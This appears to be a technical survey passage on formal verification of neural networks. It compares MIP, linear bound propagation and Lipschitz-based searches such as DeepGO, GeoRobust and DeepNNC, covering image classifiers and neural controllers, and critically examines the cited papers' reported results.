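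Finding such constraints for every group of ReLUs takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate them for only a few ReLUs, which they pick using rules designed for choosing splits. In tests on MNIST networks, adding this method to the Marabou verifier let it solve 49% more queries and reduced running time by 17%. The paper's formula for the ReLU's upper line mistakenly divides by u + l instead of u − l, which would mean dividing by zero for T's first ReLU.

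### An exact encoding with on/off variables

MIP describes an undecided ReLU exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a variable s that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

- q ≥ 0
- q ≥ p
- q ≤ u·s
- q ≤ p − l(1 − s)

If s = 0, the first and third inequalities force q = 0, the second then requires p ≤ 0, and the fourth reduces to the known bound p ≥ l. If s = 1, the second and fourth force q = p, the first then requires p ≥ 0, and the third reduces to the known bound p ≤ u. The permitted pairs (p, q) are therefore exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

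The program contains these inequalities for every undecided ReLU and an equation for each linear operation, so its solutions are exactly the values the network can compute. A solver that maximises the score finds the true maximum and an input that attains it, apart from numerical tolerances and rounding errors. The same idea works for any piecewise linear operation, including max-pooling, which returns the largest of several numbers. A sigmoid is curved, so no finite set of linear constraints and whole-number variables can describe it exactly.

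Solvers begin by relaxing the problem and allowing s to take any value from 0 to 1. For an undecided ReLU, where l is negative, the last two inequalities then become

q/u ≤ s ≤ (p − l − q)/(−l).

Some s satisfies both exactly when q ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l), where the right-hand side is CROWN's upper line. Together with q ≥ 0 and q ≥ p, this inequality encloses a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. CROWN replaces the triangle's two lower sides with a single line of slope a.

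The relaxed program's maximum for T is 0.75, at x = 0.5 with s₁ = 0.75 for the first ReLU. Since s₁ must be 0 or 1, the solver tries both. With s₁ = 0, T can't exceed 0. With s₁ = 1, the relaxed maximum is 0.5 at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU's relaxed output equals its exact output of 0. This proves that 0.5 is the maximum without splitting on the second ReLU.

The running time depends heavily on the limits l and u. Some earlier encodings replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u. For T's second ReLU, this doubles the height of the triangle's upper side at p = 0 from 0.375 to 0.75. When Tjeng and colleagues made this change in their tool, the average time per MNIST image rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds. To find good limits quickly, the tool first uses interval arithmetic, then solves a linear program only for the ReLUs that remain undecided.

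The number of undecided ReLUs predicts the running time better than the total number. These averages are for MNIST images whose pixels may each change by 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |

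For the first network, the tool determined whether each test image was misclassified or could be made so by an allowed perturbation, and found that exactly 4.38% were in one of these two groups. A gradient attack had found only 4.11%.

### The maximum of T by each method

| Method | Proved upper bound | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | One forward pass |
| CROWN, default slope | 1 | One backward pass |
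| CROWN, best slope | 0.75 | Several backward passes |
| Linear bounds, input split at 0.5 | 0.5 | Two cases |
| MIP | 0.5 | Three linear programs |
| Lipschitz search, K = 1 | 0.5 | 4 or 5 evaluations |
| Lipschitz search, K = 2 | 0.504 | 15 evaluations |
| Lipschitz search, K = √10 | 0.508 | 21 evaluations |

The scores at −1, 1 and 0 are all 0, so K = 1 gives an upper bound of 0.5, attained at both −0.5 and 0.5. The search stops after four evaluations if it tries 0.5 first, where the score is 0.5, and after five otherwise. But the analyst has to prove K = 1 first, and LipSDP proves only K ≤ 2, while the norm product gives K ≤ √10. With these larger constants, the search still reaches x = 0.5 within its first five evaluations, then uses the rest to bring the upper bound within 0.01 of the score there.

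T has one input and two ReLUs, and any of these methods can bound it almost instantly. The table shows how the methods work, but not how they compare on real networks.

### What each family needs and what makes it slow

| | Lipschitz search | Linear bound propagation with splitting | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the network | A certified K and the ability to run it | All weights, and two enclosing lines per non-linear unit | All weights, and limits on each ReLU's input |
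| Activations | Any with a certified K | Any with known enclosing lines | Piecewise linear |
| Main source of cost | Varying inputs and K/ε | Undecided units and loose bounds in deep networks | Undecided units |
| Precision | Within ε | Exact for ReLU networks if the search finishes | Exact if the search finishes |

Lipschitz-based search doesn't need the network's weights, but proving the Lipschitz constant K usually does. The exception is a network whose design guarantees a small K. Its supplier could prove K and let others run the network without revealing the weights. Linear bound propagation and mixed-integer programming could not work under those conditions.

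Lipschitz search places few restrictions on a network's layers, but their Lipschitz constants must be correct. Ruan and colleagues give a constant for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but their formula uses the layer's input scores, while the derivative depends on its output probabilities. With two classes and scores between −0.1 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.11, although the slope reaches 0.25. A search with this constant could return a false bound. A constant of 1 is always valid for softmax in the Euclidean norm, and an analyst who only needs to know which class scores highest can leave softmax out. Their constant for a sigmoid layer, half the norm of its weight matrix, is valid but twice as large as necessary.

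The number of varying inputs affects the families of methods very differently. CROWN's last step is a single sum over the inputs, so it can let all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image vary at once. A Lipschitz search that splits the input region uniformly is already infeasible with 16 inputs when K = 1 and ε = 0.05. More varying inputs affect linear bounds and MIP mostly by widening the limits on each ReLU, which leaves more ReLUs undecided.

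When only a few inputs vary, linear bound propagation can also split the input box into smaller boxes, as ReachLipBnB does. Li and colleagues call this effective for low-dimensional problems and intractable for images. In a ReLU network, the linear bounds become exact once a box is small enough that each ReLU stays either active or inactive throughout it, whereas a Lipschitz bound from the centre of the box keeps an error proportional to the box's width. For smooth activations, halving the width of a box cuts the error of well-chosen linear bounds to roughly a quarter, but cuts the error of the Lipschitz bound only to a half. Lipschitz search can therefore compete only if it evaluates many more boxes in the same time, or if the layers have no good enclosing lines.

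Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe bound propagation combined with branch and bound as the state of the art for verifying a network on its own. They say MIP encodings don't scale to large networks, and that the need for exact encodings restricts which activations a controller can use. Both techniques split on the same on/off choices, so they scale differently largely because one bounds each case faster.

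### DeepGO's 2018 comparison with its rivals

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with five other approaches in a table that is now largely out of date because of later work. MIP and three other methods are listed as limited to networks of about 300 neurons, and the fifth, SHERLOCK, to about 6,845. All five are listed as handling only ReLUs and, in some cases, max-pooling. According to the accompanying text, nobody had tested them on networks with more than six layers.

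The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to whether MIP can verify it. Tjeng and colleagues applied MIP to a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, nine convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. Training for provable robustness helped because it leaves few ReLUs undecided. On an MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs, about 298 of them undecided, the same tool could only show that between 14.4% and 30.8% of the images were vulnerable.

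Exact MIP encodings are still restricted to ReLU and max-pooling, but branch and bound in general is not, since GenBaB handles sigmoid, tanh, sine and transformer layers. The table has no row for linear bound propagation, which has since become DeepGO's main competitor.

DeepGO's own row lists networks with "millions of neurons" as within reach, but a proof also needs a certified Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful, and the best one above for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network was about 1.05 million. Ruan and colleagues state that all known layers used in classification are Lipschitz continuous, but self-attention, now common in image classifiers, is Lipschitz continuous only if its inputs are bounded. Linear bound propagation can supply those bounds.

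## Experiments on stand-alone networks

The computation needed for a Lipschitz search grows exponentially with the number of varying inputs, so DeepGO and its successors were tested on problems where few inputs vary. Some tests used networks with two inputs. Others held most pixels of an image fixed, or described a change to the whole image with a few numbers, such as an angle of rotation.

### DeepGO on networks with two inputs

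Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two earlier tools, SHERLOCK and Reluplex, at bounding the output of six small single-output networks over the box [0, 10]² with ε = 0.01. SHERLOCK finds output ranges by alternating a gradient-based local search with mixed-integer programming. Reluplex is a constraint solver that answers yes-or-no questions about ReLU networks, so finding a range takes repeated bisection.

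| Network | Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK (s) | Reluplex (s) | DeepGO (s) | SHERLOCK ÷ DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-0 | 1 | 100 | 1.9 | 115 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| N-1 | 1 | 200 | 2.4 | 838 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| N-2 | 1 | 500 | 17.8 | Timeout | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| N-3 | 1 | 500 | 7.6 | Timeout | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| N-4 | 1 | 1,000 | 477.8 | Timeout | 1.8 | 265 |
| N-5 | 6 | 250 | 588.4 | Timeout | 15.1 | 39 |

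DeepGO had the shortest time in every row. Ruan and colleagues report a 36-fold improvement over SHERLOCK, which is the ratio of the total times (1,095.9 and 30.4 seconds). N-4 and N-5 make up 97% of SHERLOCK's total, and the ratio on the other four networks is 2.2. They also report a nearly 100-fold improvement over Reluplex, which seems to be Reluplex's average time on the two networks it finished divided by DeepGO's average on all six. If both averages cover only the two networks Reluplex finished, the ratio is about 680.

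The rows compare the tools on different networks. Ruan and colleagues trained their own six networks on SHERLOCK's data, but copied the other tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper. Those times were measured on a 23-core workstation, whereas DeepGO ran in Matlab on a laptop, so the hardware favoured the other tools. The difference in weights could favour either side. In Tjeng and colleagues' MIP tests, two networks of the same design differed 39-fold in average time because they were trained differently.

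The results support the claim that DeepGO's running time doesn't simply grow with the number of neurons, since the network with 1,000 neurons took less time than either network with 500. The six-layer network took longest, but with only one network of that depth, we can't tell whether the cause was its depth, its Lipschitz constant or the shape of its output. Ruan and colleagues report neither K nor the number of evaluations. For a box of this size, uniform splitting would take about 500,000 evaluations with K = 1 and 50 million with K = 10.

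The DeepGO paper also compares running times on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each. It lists DeepGO and a branch-and-bound tool at around 10², two other tools at 10³, and Reluplex at 10⁴ to 10⁶. It gives no units, tolerance or results for individual properties, and it again takes the other tools' times from another paper. Neither comparison includes a tool that uses linear bound propagation.

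### DeepGO on images with eight varying pixels

In a second experiment, Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They picked 20 images, two of each digit, and chose four groups of eight pixels by hand. In each analysis, the pixels in one group could take any brightness from 0 to 1 while the rest of the image stayed fixed. They ran 560 analyses, one for each combination of image, group and network, all with ε = 0.05.

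In one case, a network was 99.95% confident that an image showed a 0, and DeepGO gave a range of 74.36% to 99.98% for that confidence. The confidences for all digits sum to 100%, so no other digit could exceed 25.64%, and the label could not change. Even if the lower bound were too high by the full tolerance of 5 percentage points, the confidence would be at least 69.36%, and the label would stay the same.

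For another network and an image of a 9, the range was 1.8% to 100%. The low end comes from an actual image that the network classifies as an 8, so the failure is real regardless of the value of K. No network was safe on every image and pixel group. Ruan and colleagues suggest that moderately deep networks are safer than very shallow or very deep ones, but seven networks, which also differ in layer types, are too few to establish this.

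The proofs of safety do depend on K, and their cost makes it doubtful that the experiment used certified constants. For the same image of a 9, a third network's confidence had a range of 94.2% to 100%. Suppose that this is the true range and K = 1. An evaluation can then prove the lower bound, to within the tolerance of 0.05, only up to a distance of

(1 − 0.942 + 0.05) / K = 0.108.

Covering the whole eight-dimensional box with balls of this radius takes at least 13 million evaluations. With K = 10, the minimum is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ evaluations, which would take 42 years at a million per second. A certified constant below 10 would be unusually small for a deep image network, even when only eight pixels can vary.

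Ruan and colleagues report no running times or Lipschitz constants for these 560 analyses. The searches may have finished because DeepGO used its optional rule for estimating K, but the resulting ranges would then be unproven.

### DeepAgn on recurrent networks

DeepAgn applies the same nested search to recurrent networks and to hybrids of recurrent and convolutional layers, using only the confidences that the network returns. Zhang and colleagues use it to find the maximum safe radius, the largest distance an input can move without changing its label. At each radius, DeepAgn computes the range of confidence in the correct label and in a chosen wrong label. A binary search then finds the radius at which the two ranges meet.

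This procedure can underestimate the radius because the lowest confidence in the correct label and the highest confidence in the wrong one may occur at different inputs. The ranges then meet before any input changes its label. Minimizing the difference between the two confidences would avoid this.

These experiments use a tool from *POPQORN* (2019) for comparison. It verifies plain recurrent networks as well as LSTMs and GRUs, which use gates to control what the network remembers. The tool encloses the non-linear parts of the network between planes and returns a radius it can prove safe, usually smaller than the maximum safe radius. The networks below have 64 hidden neurons and differ in the length of their input sequence.

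| Network | DeepAgn radius | DeepAgn time (s) | POPQORN radius | POPQORN time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, length 4 | 0.134 | 254 | 0.033 | 1.3 |
| Plain, length 14 | 0.325 | 228 | 0.234 | 12 |
| Plain, length 56 | 0.437 | 314 | No result | No result |
| LSTM, length 4 | 0.320 | 251 | 0.0004 | 308 |
| LSTM, length 14 | 0.388 | 382 | 0.012 | 401 |
| LSTM, length 56 | 0.634 | 492 | 0.031 | 557 |

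A second set of tests varied the number of hidden neurons. Across both sets, DeepAgn's radius was 1.4 to 6.3 times POPQORN's on plain networks and about 20 to 800 times on LSTMs. DeepAgn was much slower on plain networks and somewhat faster on LSTMs. POPQORN's radius is 0.2038 for both 16 and 256 hidden neurons, which may be a copying error.

A larger radius is better only if both tools varied the same inputs, and Zhang and colleagues do not state in their main text how many inputs DeepAgn varied in these tests. That number could account for much of the difference in radius. Suppose a network adds up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and keeps its label as long as the sum falls by less than 1. The safe radius in the maximum norm is 1/784 if every pixel can change and 1/8 if only eight can, so an exact tool that varied eight pixels would report a radius 98 times as large as one that varied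 them all.

DeepAgn and POPQORN may not have varied the same inputs. DeepAgn treats each varying pixel as another dimension of the search, and Zhang and colleagues found that its running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In their case studies, they varied six pixels of an image and a handful of the 8,000 values in an audio recording. POPQORN's linear bounds can let every input vary at once. If both tools did vary the same few inputs, the results would be good evidence that DeepAgn gives tighter answers, especially for LSTMs.

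The case studies apply DeepAgn to a range of networks, including one with convolutional and LSTM layers that reads names from scanned documents. DeepAgn found an image for which this network gave 48.40% confidence to a wrong letter and 48.17% to the right one, so the image lies close to the boundary between the two labels. DeepAgn can guarantee that no image closer to the original changes the label only if the Lipschitz constant K is valid. In a test where K was too small, it returned a false radius.

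In the audio results, Zhang and colleagues give 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius, but they also describe the network as safe for a perturbation of 0.2. At least one of these statements is wrong unless the two numbers measure different things.

### GeoRobust on rotated, scaled and shifted images

Rotating an image changes nearly all of its pixels, but a single angle determines every change. Wang and colleagues therefore place the transformation in front of the classifier and search over the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels, using the classifier's margin as the score. Rotation and scaling need one parameter each, and translation needs two, so the search has four inputs, compared with 150,528 for a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels.

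GeoRobust searches with a modified version of DIRECT. Wang and colleagues rescale each parameter's range to length 1 and prove that the search reaches an error of ε in at most about (K/ε)ⁿ rounds, where n is the number of parameters. If K/ε = 10, the bound is about 10,000 rounds for four parameters. If the method searched over the pixels directly, the bound would be about 10 to the power of 150,528.

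The small number of inputs comes with a large certified constant. Wang and colleagues' bound allows the brightness of one pixel in a 224 by 224 image to change up to 448 times as fast as the scaling factor. If all 150,528 values changed at that rate, the image's Euclidean rate of change would be about 174,000, which would then be multiplied by the network's own constant. GeoRobust avoids this by using an estimated constant, so it provides no proof for the images it counts as "verified".

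Wang and colleagues also adapted DIRECT to graphics processors, which can evaluate a batch of images in little more time than a single image. GeoRobust splits more boxes in each round than DIRECT, so it uses more evaluations in total but fewer rounds.

They tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on rotations of up to 20° either way, scaling by up to 10%, and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. The search averaged between 805 and 1,661 evaluations per image and took 3 to 11 seconds. These are six of the classifiers:

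| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Correct on original images | Correct after the worst change found | Estimated to be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

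The drop from the original accuracy to the accuracy after the worst change is solid evidence of weakness, because each lost image has a specific transformation that makes the classifier fail. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more robust. The relationship is loose, since ResNet50 kept 54.0% with 26 million parameters and one ViT kept only 23.4% with 88 million. Models with more parameters also tend to differ in design and training.

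A separate test on ResNet50 compared GeoRobust with simpler searches over all four parameters. GeoRobust reduced accuracy from 74% to 46% with about 1,300 evaluations per image, in 4.5 seconds. A grid of 100,000 points also reduced accuracy to 46%, but took 251 seconds, while 8,000 random points reduced it only to 49%. GeoRobust is therefore an efficient way to find transformations that cause misclassification when the search has only a few dimensions.

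The comparison with other verifiers is harder to interpret, because a method can get the top score without proving robustness. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, GeoRobust counted 74.8% of images as robust, compared with 70.6% for TSS and 62.5% for DeepG. Wang and colleagues took the TSS and DeepG figures from two other papers. TSS adds random noise to the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, while DeepG gives a proof. A search of 2,000 grid points also scored 74.8%, because it counted as robust every image for which it found no failure.

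### Using Lipschitz optimisation only on the pixels

The network's Lipschitz constant is the main obstacle to a proof in the searches above. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, avoid it by applying Lipschitz optimisation to the image transformation alone. As the angle of a rotation changes, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. Their method encloses each curve between straight lines:

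1. Sample the curve at many angles, and use linear programming to fit lines that lie just below and just above the samples.
2. Use a Lipschitz search to bound how far the curve can cross these lines between samples.
3. Move the lines outwards by that bound, so that they enclose the whole curve.
4. Give the lines for all pixels to an existing verifier, which analyses the network.

The toy function T shows why the second step is necessary. Suppose a pixel's brightness follows T as a parameter goes from −1 to 1. The brightness is 0 at the sampled points −1, 0 and 1, so the fitted upper line is 0, but the brightness reaches 0.5 between samples. A Lipschitz search finds a point where the brightness is 0.5 above the line and proves that it is never more than 0.5 + ε above it. Raising the line by 0.5 + ε therefore makes it a valid bound.

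K is much easier to certify here than for a network because the brightness curve has a known formula between neighbouring pixels of the original image. The method can therefore bound the curve's slope in each such region and take the largest bound. The search also has only one input per transformation parameter, and the size of the network does not affect it.

DeepG already used this approach with one line on each side. Batten and colleagues use two, which fit a curve with a sharp peak more closely. The best single upper line for T is (x + 1)/3, and the area between it and zero is 2/3. Adding the line 1 − x reduces the area to 1/2. More lines would not help in this example, because these two already form the tightest convex enclosure.

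They tested the lines with VENUS, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on 50 MNIST images with a limit of 30 minutes for each. These are the percentages of images that VENUS proved robust for a small convolutional network:

| Transformation | One line on each side | Two lines on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling | 0% | 10% |
| Translation | 0% | 32% |

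The abstract's claim of "up to 32% more" cases matches the gains in shearing and translation. Each gain is 32 percentage points on a single network, or 16 images. The improvement was at most 6 points on a fully connected network with two layers and at most 2 points on one with six. Both versions used the same verifier, so this comparison isolates the effect of the lines better than the comparisons between separate tools do.

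Some of the reported counterexamples cannot be real. For the two-layer network under shearing, VENUS proved 20% of images robust with single lines and found counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines, the figures were 26% and 74%. If both runs used the same images, VENUS reported counterexamples for at least three images in the first run and proved those same images robust in the second. The likely reason is that VENUS searches all images that fit between the lines, including many that no shearing produces. The same problem may affect the six-layer network, where two lines raised the share of images with counterexamples by 20 to 54 percentage points.

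Batten and colleagues also compared their results with DeepG's published ones. On CIFAR-10 images under combined rotation and shearing, DeepG proved 54.2% robust, while VENUS proved 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two. They acknowledge that most of this improvement came from the verifier and not from the extra lines. They attribute the small effect of the second line to the narrow range of each subproblem, over which the brightness curves are nearly straight.

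### Comparisons from 2026

Two groups have since built on this hybrid method. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended it to changes in how a flat scene, such as a traffic sign, appears when the camera moves. When the camera turns, a pixel's position depends on a fraction whose denominator can reach zero, in which case there is no valid Lipschitz constant. In their tests this happened only at angles of 72° or more, far outside the range they studied.

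They first reimplemented Batten and colleagues' method and compared the two versions on ordinary rotations. For rotations of 5°, the average time to compute the lines fell from 87.6 to 7.0 seconds on MNIST and from 910 to 99 seconds on CIFAR-10. At 20°, the CIFAR-10 time fell by only 40%, but the enclosed area was 7% smaller. They also added angles that the earlier version had left out of the search for the steepest slope. Omitting them can make K too small, so the earlier lines may not always have been valid.

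With the new version, VENUS proved 25% of MNIST images and 7% of CIFAR-10 images robust to a sideways turn of up to 5°. It proved none of the traffic-sign images robust to any of the six camera movements tested. Durand and colleagues attribute the low figures to weaknesses in the networks. That is probably true in some cases, but a proof can also fail because some images that lie between the linear bounds could not result from any camera movement, or because the verifier times out, which happened 178 times in the traffic-sign tests.

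Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, introduced Super-DeepG, a redesign of DeepG for graphics processors. They replaced DeepG's adaptive Lipschitz search with a uniform grid. If the parameter's range has width d, a grid of N equal pieces leaves an error of at most K·d/(2N), so they can calculate the necessary N in advance. The grid needs more evaluations, but the processor runs them all in parallel, across all pixels. CROWN or a similar method then analyses the network.

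DeepG and Super-DeepG both proved 98 of 100 MNIST images robust to rotations of up to 30° in either direction when they split the range into 1° intervals. DeepG took an average of 211 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds. This 526-fold speedup comes from both a better algorithm and better hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

The comparison with Batten and colleagues' method depends on how finely each tool splits the range. Cohen and colleagues could not run its verifier, so they took the method's figures from Batten and colleagues' paper.

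| Method | Interval | Images proved robust, of 98 | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batten and colleagues | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.14 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

When the intervals are the same width, the two-line method with an exact verifier proves more. Batten and colleagues advise against fine splitting because every interval requires another run of the verifier, but this argument is weaker when each run takes milliseconds. Nobody has reported results for their method at 1°, so the table doesn't show whether it would also reach 98. The 6° figure is also in some doubt, because they describe their intervals as 3° wide.

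Super-DeepG can also prove robustness for larger networks, though for few images. On a TinyImageNet classifier with no special training for rotations, it proved 18% of images robust to rotations of up to 5°, taking 3.7 seconds per image. GeoRobust handles much larger ImageNet models and four parameters at once in similar times, but it only estimates its lower bound.

These 2026 comparisons test ways of describing the input, and none runs a Lipschitz search on the network itself. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) includes a Lipschitz method alongside α-CROWN and β-CROWN, but that method only computes the norm product and does no search. Recent papers that compare DeepGO or GeoRobust with current verifiers are hard to find and may not exist. A fair test would run DeepGO and a bound-propagation tool with input splitting on the same networks,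 boxes and machine, and would count the time needed to certify K.

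## Experiments on neural controllers in feedback loops

A controller's network takes a machine's state as input, so it usually has few inputs. The systems below have between 2 and 12 state variables, while even a small image has hundreds of pixels. Entesari and colleagues argue that splitting the input box works well when there are few inputs and each can vary widely. Over a large box, many ReLUs can be on for some inputs and off for others, and halving the box along one state variable can leave several of them always on or always off within a half.

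In a feedback loop, the output of one step determines the input of the next, so any looseness in the bounds can grow over time.

### How errors grow from step to step

Suppose a system rotates its two-variable state by 45° at each step and starts in an upright square centred on zero. The true set of states is always a square of the same size. A method that encloses the states in an upright box must fit the box around a tilted square, which makes its sides √2 times as long, and the next step starts from the whole box. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Every bound here is exact, so all the error comes from the shape of the enclosure.

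Errors also build up in a system with a single state variable, where shape plays no part. If each search adds up to ε at both ends of the interval and each step stretches distances by at most K, the error at either end after t steps is at most

ε·(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵗ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01, this stays below 0.02 for K = 0.5, however long the system runs. For K = 1.5 it reaches 1.13 after ten steps.

### DeepNNC: a separate search for each time

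*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) avoids this growth by starting every calculation from the initial states. Its tool, DeepNNC, treats the state at a chosen time as a function of the initial state alone. Each evaluation of this function simulates the whole loop up to that time, and a nested sawtooth search like DeepGO's bounds each state variable. DeepNNC runs a separate search for each time, so an error at one time does not affect the results at later times.

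The search requires this function to be Lipschitz continuous. The machine follows a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), and the network reads the state every δ seconds and holds its command u constant in between. Let Lₓ and Lᵤ be Lipschitz constants of f in the state and the command, and Lₙ the network's constant. If two states are a distance d apart, their commands differ by at most Lₙ·d, which can add up to Lᵤ·Lₙ·δ·d to the distance during one control step. The machine's own dynamics can stretch distances by a factor of up to e^(Lₓδ). One control step therefore multiplies the distance by at most

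(1 + Lᵤ·Lₙ·δ)·e^(Lₓδ).

Zhang and colleagues then unroll the loop into a chain of copies of the controller and the machine, with one factor for each step.

This proves that a constant exists, but it can be very large. For the system x′ = u with the controller u = −x and δ = 0.1, the formula allows distances to grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, while the real system shrinks them by a factor of 0.9. After 60 steps, the formula gives K ≈ 304, while the best constant is about 0.002. A good controller pulls states together, but the formula doesn't account for this because it uses only the strength of the controller's response, not its direction. With K = 304 and ε = 0.01, a search over an initial range of length 1 would need more than 15,000 simulations, even though the final state hardly varies.

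DeepNNC uses estimates instead, partly because its designers wanted a tool that needs no access to the system's internals. One version takes the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points and multiplies it by a factor r > 1. Another gives each gap its own constant,

r·max(slopes of this gap and its two neighbours, M·d/D),

where M is the steepest slope so far, d the width of the gap and D the width of the widest one. Narrow gaps then rely on local slopes and wide gaps on the global one.

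Zhang and colleagues prove that DeepNNC's bounds are sound even if a user stops the search early, but the proof assumes that these constants are valid. They justify the estimate by its limit as the gaps shrink to zero, but a search stops long before then and leaves some gaps wide. On the toy function T, which is 0 at both ends of [−1, 1], the first estimate is 0 for any r. As printed, the algorithm would stop there and report that T is 0 on the whole interval.

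The experiments compared DeepNNC with ReachNN*, Verisig 2.0 and a version of SHERLOCK for feedback loops on six benchmark systems with four controllers each. The other three tools all use Taylor models, which are polynomials with proven error bounds. DeepNNC handled all 24 controllers, taking between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds for each. SHERLOCK works only with the ReLU controllers, and Verisig 2.0 only with the sigmoid and tanh ones.

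Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNNC was on average 768 times as fast as ReachNN*, 56 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 and 37 times as fast as SHERLOCK. One benchmark accounts for 95% of ReachNN*'s total time, and on the other five combined, DeepNNC was about 82 times as fast as ReachNN*. These times are for computing the reachable set at a single moment. The Taylor-model tools carry a set forward through time, so they also enclose the earlier states, while DeepNNC would need another search for each earlier moment. DeepNNC is also faster partly because it uses estimated constants where the other tools compute proven error bounds.

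DeepNNC computed smaller sets than the other tools in all six accuracy tests, by 4% to 77% compared with Verisig 2.0. Its sets were 1.8 to 26 times as large as the area covered by 1,000 simulated trajectories, according to figures from Zhang and colleagues, who nevertheless describe them as slightly larger. All the simulated states lay inside the computed sets, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a reachable state outside them.

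Their case study, an airplane with 12 state variables, does not depend on K. With six of the variables starting between 0.9 and 1 and the rest at zero, DeepNNC found that the airplane leaves its permitted range within two seconds. A single simulated flight can confirm such a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also list the airplane benchmark's requirement as false.

### Rotated rectangles in ReachLipBnB

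Entesari and colleagues keep the step-by-step approach but choose a better shape. Their method, ReachLipBnB, covers linear machines with a neural controller f, where the next state is Ax + Bf(x). It encloses the states at each step in a rectangle that can point in any direction:

1. Simulate some trajectories from the initial set.
2. At each step, apply principal component analysis to the simulated states. This finds the direction in which they spread most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on.
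3. Along each direction, use the branch-and-bound search with a certified K to find the lowest and highest value that the next state can take.
4. Use these limits as the sides of the next rectangle, and repeat from there.

In the rotation example, the rectangle would turn with the states and never grow, apart from the search tolerance.

The result is sound whatever the simulated trajectories look like. They determine only the directions, and any set of perpendicular directions can serve as coordinate axes. The search then proves limits on each coordinate that hold for every state reachable from the previous rectangle, so the new rectangle contains all of these states. Unrepresentative trajectories can only make the rectangle larger than necessary.

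The search needs a Lipschitz constant for the whole map from one state to the next, and Entesari and colleagues extend LipSDP to certify one. Treating the machine and the controller together matters because they often work against each other. Suppose the next state is x + u, with

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) = −0.5x.

LipSDP proves a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the controller output u. Adding the machine's own constant of 1 gives a bound of 2 for the sum x + u. Applying LipSDP directly to x + u lowers the bound to 1, and the smallest valid constant is 0.5.

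Their main timing test used a double integrator, a standard model with a position and a velocity, over five time steps. The controller had two hidden layers, with 10 and 5 neurons. Reach-LP, which splits the input box and bounds each part with CROWN, took 0.89 seconds, and Reach-SDP, which uses semidefinite programming, took 2.01. ReachLipBnB's results depended on the tolerance and on two variations of the method:

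| Tolerance ε | Standard: branches, time (s) | Extra splitting for each bound | Controller with a smaller K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100, 0.99 | 500, 1.06 | 200, 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 4,300, 1.20 | 2,300, 1.57 | 1,500, 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 8,800, 1.52 | 5,200, 2.38 | 2,900, 1.23 |

The standard times fit a fixed part of about 0.9 seconds plus 0.07 milliseconds per branch. The fixed part probably comes mostly from certifying the Lipschitz constants. It explains why the controller with a smaller K cut the number of branches by 65% to 82% but the time by only 4% to 19%. Extra splitting, which bounds four smaller parts of each box to tighten the bound on the whole, also reduced the number of branches but made the search slower.

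ReachLipBnB was competitive with bound propagation on a problem with two inputs and 15 hidden neurons. The comparison is rough because neither competing method solves to a stated tolerance.

Entesari and colleagues also ran the method for 12 steps on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) modelled with six state variables. They report no running time. The initial box was small, with each velocity varying by only 0.0002, so this test gives little evidence of how the method performs on large input sets.

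### HITAB: using the gradient and the curvature

A Lipschitz bound assumes the score could change at the maximum rate in every direction. For a smooth network, such as one built from tanh units, the gradient at the centre of a box shows how fast the score actually changes there. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, shows how the gradient changes. HITAB, the method of Entesari and Fazlyab, uses both.

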